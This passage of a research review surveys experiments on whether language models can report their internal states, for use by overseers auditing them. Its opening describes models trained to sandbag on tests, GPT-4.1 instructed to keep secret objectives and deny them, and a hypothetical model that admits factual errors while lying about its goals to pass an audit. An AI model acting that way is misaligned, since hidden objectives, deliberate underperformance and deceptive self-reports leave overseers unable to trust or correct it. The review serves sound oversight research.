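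Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that another team had trained to sandbag on tests. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the introspection adapter, 33% of the models' answers mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 16% for similar models that didn't sandbag. A sandbagging model is therefore about twice as likely to give such an answer, so an overseer who initially gives sandbagging a 10% chance should raise it to about 19% after seeing one. That may justify a closer look at the model, but not much more.

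A model's willingness to admit something can be trained separately from its ability to detect it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 objectives, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep them secret. When asked, it always denied having one. They then finetuned it on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully stated whether the answer was correct. Afterward, it admitted to nearly all its secret objectives and almost never confessed to one it didn't have. It still pursued its objectives as successfully as before.

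The secret objectives were in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat text it could see. The experiment shows that training can overcome an instruction to lie, but not that a model can discover an objective it learned in training.

In all these experiments, researchers trained or instructed the models to deny their traits. None tested a model whose own goals gave it a stake in the audit's result, a problem discussed earlier. Further training may override a trained habit of denial fairly easily. But a model that recognized the audit and wanted to pass it could learn to admit its factual errors and still lie about its goals.

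## Experiments on reporting internal states

A model that forecasts a 90% chance of success may have based this on the task description, as an informed outsider could. But it may also have used information about its own processing that no record of past outcomes contains, such as whether it has retrieved a fact or is guessing. Researchers using probes have found a weak signal of this kind in models' hidden states on factual questions, but the signal can improve a forecast only if it affects what the model reports.

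A model's description of its internal state is hard to check, because normally nobody knows what state the model is in. Researchers get around this by creating a state themselves or by choosing one they can measure.

### Injecting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested nine Claude models, all now more than a year old. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The resulting vector roughly represents the concept.

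Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept's vector to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and replied. On control trials, Lindsey added nothing, so any report of an injection was a false alarm.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because an injected vector also pushes the model to talk about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, unexpectedly used the word "amphitheaters", and then changed its answer.

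Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injections at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The other models did worse. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, which shows a rate below about 3%. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

At these rates, a report of an injection is strong evidence, but a denial is weak evidence. If half of the trials contain an injection and the model reports 20% of the injections, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. The model also did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

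In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations when it judges whether it intended an output, and a researcher who alters them can make that judgment wrong.

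Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and notes that models never encounter injections in training or ordinary use. The mechanism behind the ability may be shallow and specialized. Models also added details that nobody could check, such as saying that an injected thought felt "overly intense". The experiment supports only the models' reports that a concept was injected and which concept it was.

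### Detection in other models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Both studies count a detection even if the model names the wrong concept.

| Model | Injections detected | Detected and correctly named | False alarms |
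|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, best setting | | About 20% | None in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B, depending on the layer | 4% to 54% | 1% to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the layer | 4% to 32% | 1% to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | 40% to 42% | | 42% |

The rates for Qwen and Llama leave out incoherent replies, which were common at some layers.

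Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported injections as often when there were none as when there were. Developers released versions of another model, OLMo, from several stages of training, and it could tell the two cases apart once it had been trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

Assistant training can also hide the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Suppressing the internal direction for refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 11% to 64%, but also caused some false alarms. If injections and controls are equally common, a report of an injection from the modified Gemma raises the probability that one occurred from 50% to 90%. A denial lowers it to 28%, compared with 47% for a denial from the ordinary Gemma.

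*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied injections by default, although its internal activity showed signs of them that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a model's denial under one prompt that it lacks the information.

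In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no sign that eight smaller models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could detect interventions. Their reports separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The models' size may partly explain this, though Ferrara also altered other kinds of internal components. The information was present inside the models, since probes detected interventions with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models with the most carefully calibrated interventions. A model finetuned to report interventions classified all of its 200 test trials correctly.

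One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed. But its confidence in that answer was lower after real interventions than after sham ones, and distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.65. This result comes from a single model, but it is a reason for overseers to ask for a probability as well as a yes or no.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

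Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 75% of 4,733 cases, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong answers should have been related to it.

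Their explanation for the correct guesses is that the vector keeps pushing the model toward the concept until it says the word. Three further results support this:

- When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but at many layers it mentioned the concept much less.
- Making the concept word appear in the model's previous reply helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection.
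- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones could take about 43.

The study also found a weakness in the usual count of false alarms, which comes from control trials with no injection. Those trials can't show whether an injection makes a model say yes to questions in general. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Even at one of the layers where the two rates differed most, it said that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. These rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so the model still detected some injections, but a simple detection rate overstates how often it did.

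Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether the detection is specific to altered activations. In Lindsey's design, every trial with altered activations is also an unusual trial, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something is odd. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

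Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could choose only between "injection" and "no intervention". But they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. When they had a third option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern but failed the three-option test.

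These results limit what an overseer can infer when a model reports that something has altered its internal state. The model may only be reacting to a strange prompt, which the overseer could have noticed by reading it. The results don't show that Claude would fail, since only Anthropic could run the experiment on the Claude models Lindsey used. They also leave open whether training could teach a model to tell the two cases apart.

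### Answers available from the text

In other experiments, the model may not need access to its internal states to succeed. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) measured a model's activations while it read short descriptions of actions, such as expressing love or hatred to a crying baby. They used these measurements to sort the descriptions into two groups, showed the model some examples labeled by group, and asked it to label new ones. The model succeeded, which made it appear to know its own activations.

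Singh and colleagues found that the labels were largely predictable from the text. In one version, the labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations, so the model could succeed by judging the ethics of each action. When the researchers trained the probe on shuffled ethical labels, the probe still measured something real in the activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. In another version, the labels followed the main direction in which the activations varied. A simple classifier that saw only the input's word representations, before the model had processed them, did at least as well as the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a related finding that standard benchmarks for describing a model's internal states in words can be solved without access to those states.

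Song and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Comșa and Shanahan had earlier described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly inferred its own temperature. Song and colleagues repeated this with two GPT and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and asked for sentences that were "factual", "crazy" or neither. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

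The researchers then showed each sentence and a description of its prompt to the other models. The model that had written the sentence judged the temperature no better than the other models did, and none did better than chance.

Temperature is difficult for a model to report, though, because the setting takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities for the next token. The network contains no temperature value to read, so a model could only infer the setting from words in its text to which it had assigned low probability. Failure to report temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report states that the network does compute, such as its uncertainty between two answers.

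### Reporting how it weighs a decision

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied how much weight a model gives to different considerations, which is closer to what an overseer might want to know. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher weighted total.

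The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then had each model make new choices and used these to estimate the weights it was applying. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, compared with the finetuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
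| Finetuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights no one had trained, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights no one had trained, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense because the weights were random, and the original models' reports confirm this. The finetuned models couldn't have inferred the weights from their choices either, because they gave the reports in separate conversations. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Training on accurate reports reduced the unexplained share to about 45%.

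The last two rows are more relevant to overseers because nobody had implanted those weights. They are also harder to interpret because they concern new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and another model could probably guess some of Valjean's preferences too.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Finetuning the models on choices might also have taught them to give matching descriptions without introspection, just as a single change that makes a model more risk-seeking can alter both its gambles and its answers about them. The reports are accurate to some degree under either explanation. But an overseer who has 50 of a model's choices can estimate the weights with ordinary statistics, as the researchers did, so the reports are most useful when the overseer has few choices to analyze.

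### Training a model to sense its own processing

Proprioception is the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, October 2026) proposes a counterpart for language models. It covers states that arise in normal operation, don't appear in the text, and have a correct value that a researcher can look up.

Most of the examples come from models in which a router activates only a few of the network's many blocks, called "experts", for each token. One question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". One of the models, Qwen3.6-35B, has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess is almost always wrong. Other questions are which next token the model gave the third-highest probability, or how uncertain its prediction was.

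Training a model on such questions can change the states it is asked to report. Blandfort and Pawar had the same problem when they trained models to predict their own habits. Geiping dealt with this problem by reading the correct answer from the model's current computation at every training step. Where training changed the correct answer, the trained models mostly gave the new one.

The models learned to answer most kinds of question, including those about experts and about uncertainty, with little effect on their other abilities. They did not learn to report what share of the total weight went to the leading expert. Accuracy varied considerably between models, particularly on questions about text the model itself had written.

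One test checked whether the reports follow the actual state or only what the text makes likely. When two experts are almost tied, rounding differences can decide which one comes first, and these differences depend on whether the computer processes a text alone or with others. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts but could only guess which came first. It may therefore have inferred the likely choice from the text instead of reading the actual one. However, when Geiping artificially changed the choice of expert, the reports matched the altered choice more often than chance, except when a random expert was put first. So the reports depend partly on the internal state, but they miss its finest details.

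### Introspection and usefulness

Whether any of these results show introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues use a demanding one, which requires a model to have a state that represents another of its states, such as one that represents an answer as a guess. To show that accurate reports are not enough, they describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, but nobody would call it introspection.

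None of these experiments meets that standard. Lindsey acknowledges not having shown such a representation directly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off other features, which produce a "no" by default. This mechanism is more complex than a size threshold, but it could still be an anomaly detector. Lederman and Mahowald, who also worked on the temperature study, accept a weaker standard and conclude that open-weight models seem able to introspect.

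Even the simple rule would make a useful alarm, so an overseer doesn't have to settle this. Song and colleagues' comparison with an outsider is more practical, but its result depends on what the outsider can see. If outsiders have only the text, they can't detect an injection before it affects the output, so a model that reports 20% of injections gives them new information. An outsider with access to the activations can use a probe, which in Ferrara's experiments detected far more injections than the models reported. Likewise, a developer can look up the chosen expert in a log.

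Researchers could grade all of these reports only because they had another way to get the answer. Self-reports would be most valuable where no such way exists, so it matters whether training on checkable reports also improves uncheckable ones. Plunkett and colleagues found that the improvement carried over from reports of implanted weights to reports of ordinary ones, but both sets of weights concern the same kind of decision. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that parts of a model that detect injected anomalies also help it report signals that arise naturally, though the overlap was moderate. Geiping's training left honesty and truthfulness broadly unchanged.

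A self-forecast should reflect whatever determines whether the model will succeed, but a model can easily report a different internal state. Lindsey cites earlier research in which a model's mechanism for recognizing the names of people and things was separate from the one that retrieved facts about them. A model may therefore be confident because a name is familiar, even when it has failed to retrieve the relevant fact. To test whether training on internal reports helps, researchers could have a model forecast its success before and after such training, and compare both sets of forecasts with those of an outsider who sees the same tasks.
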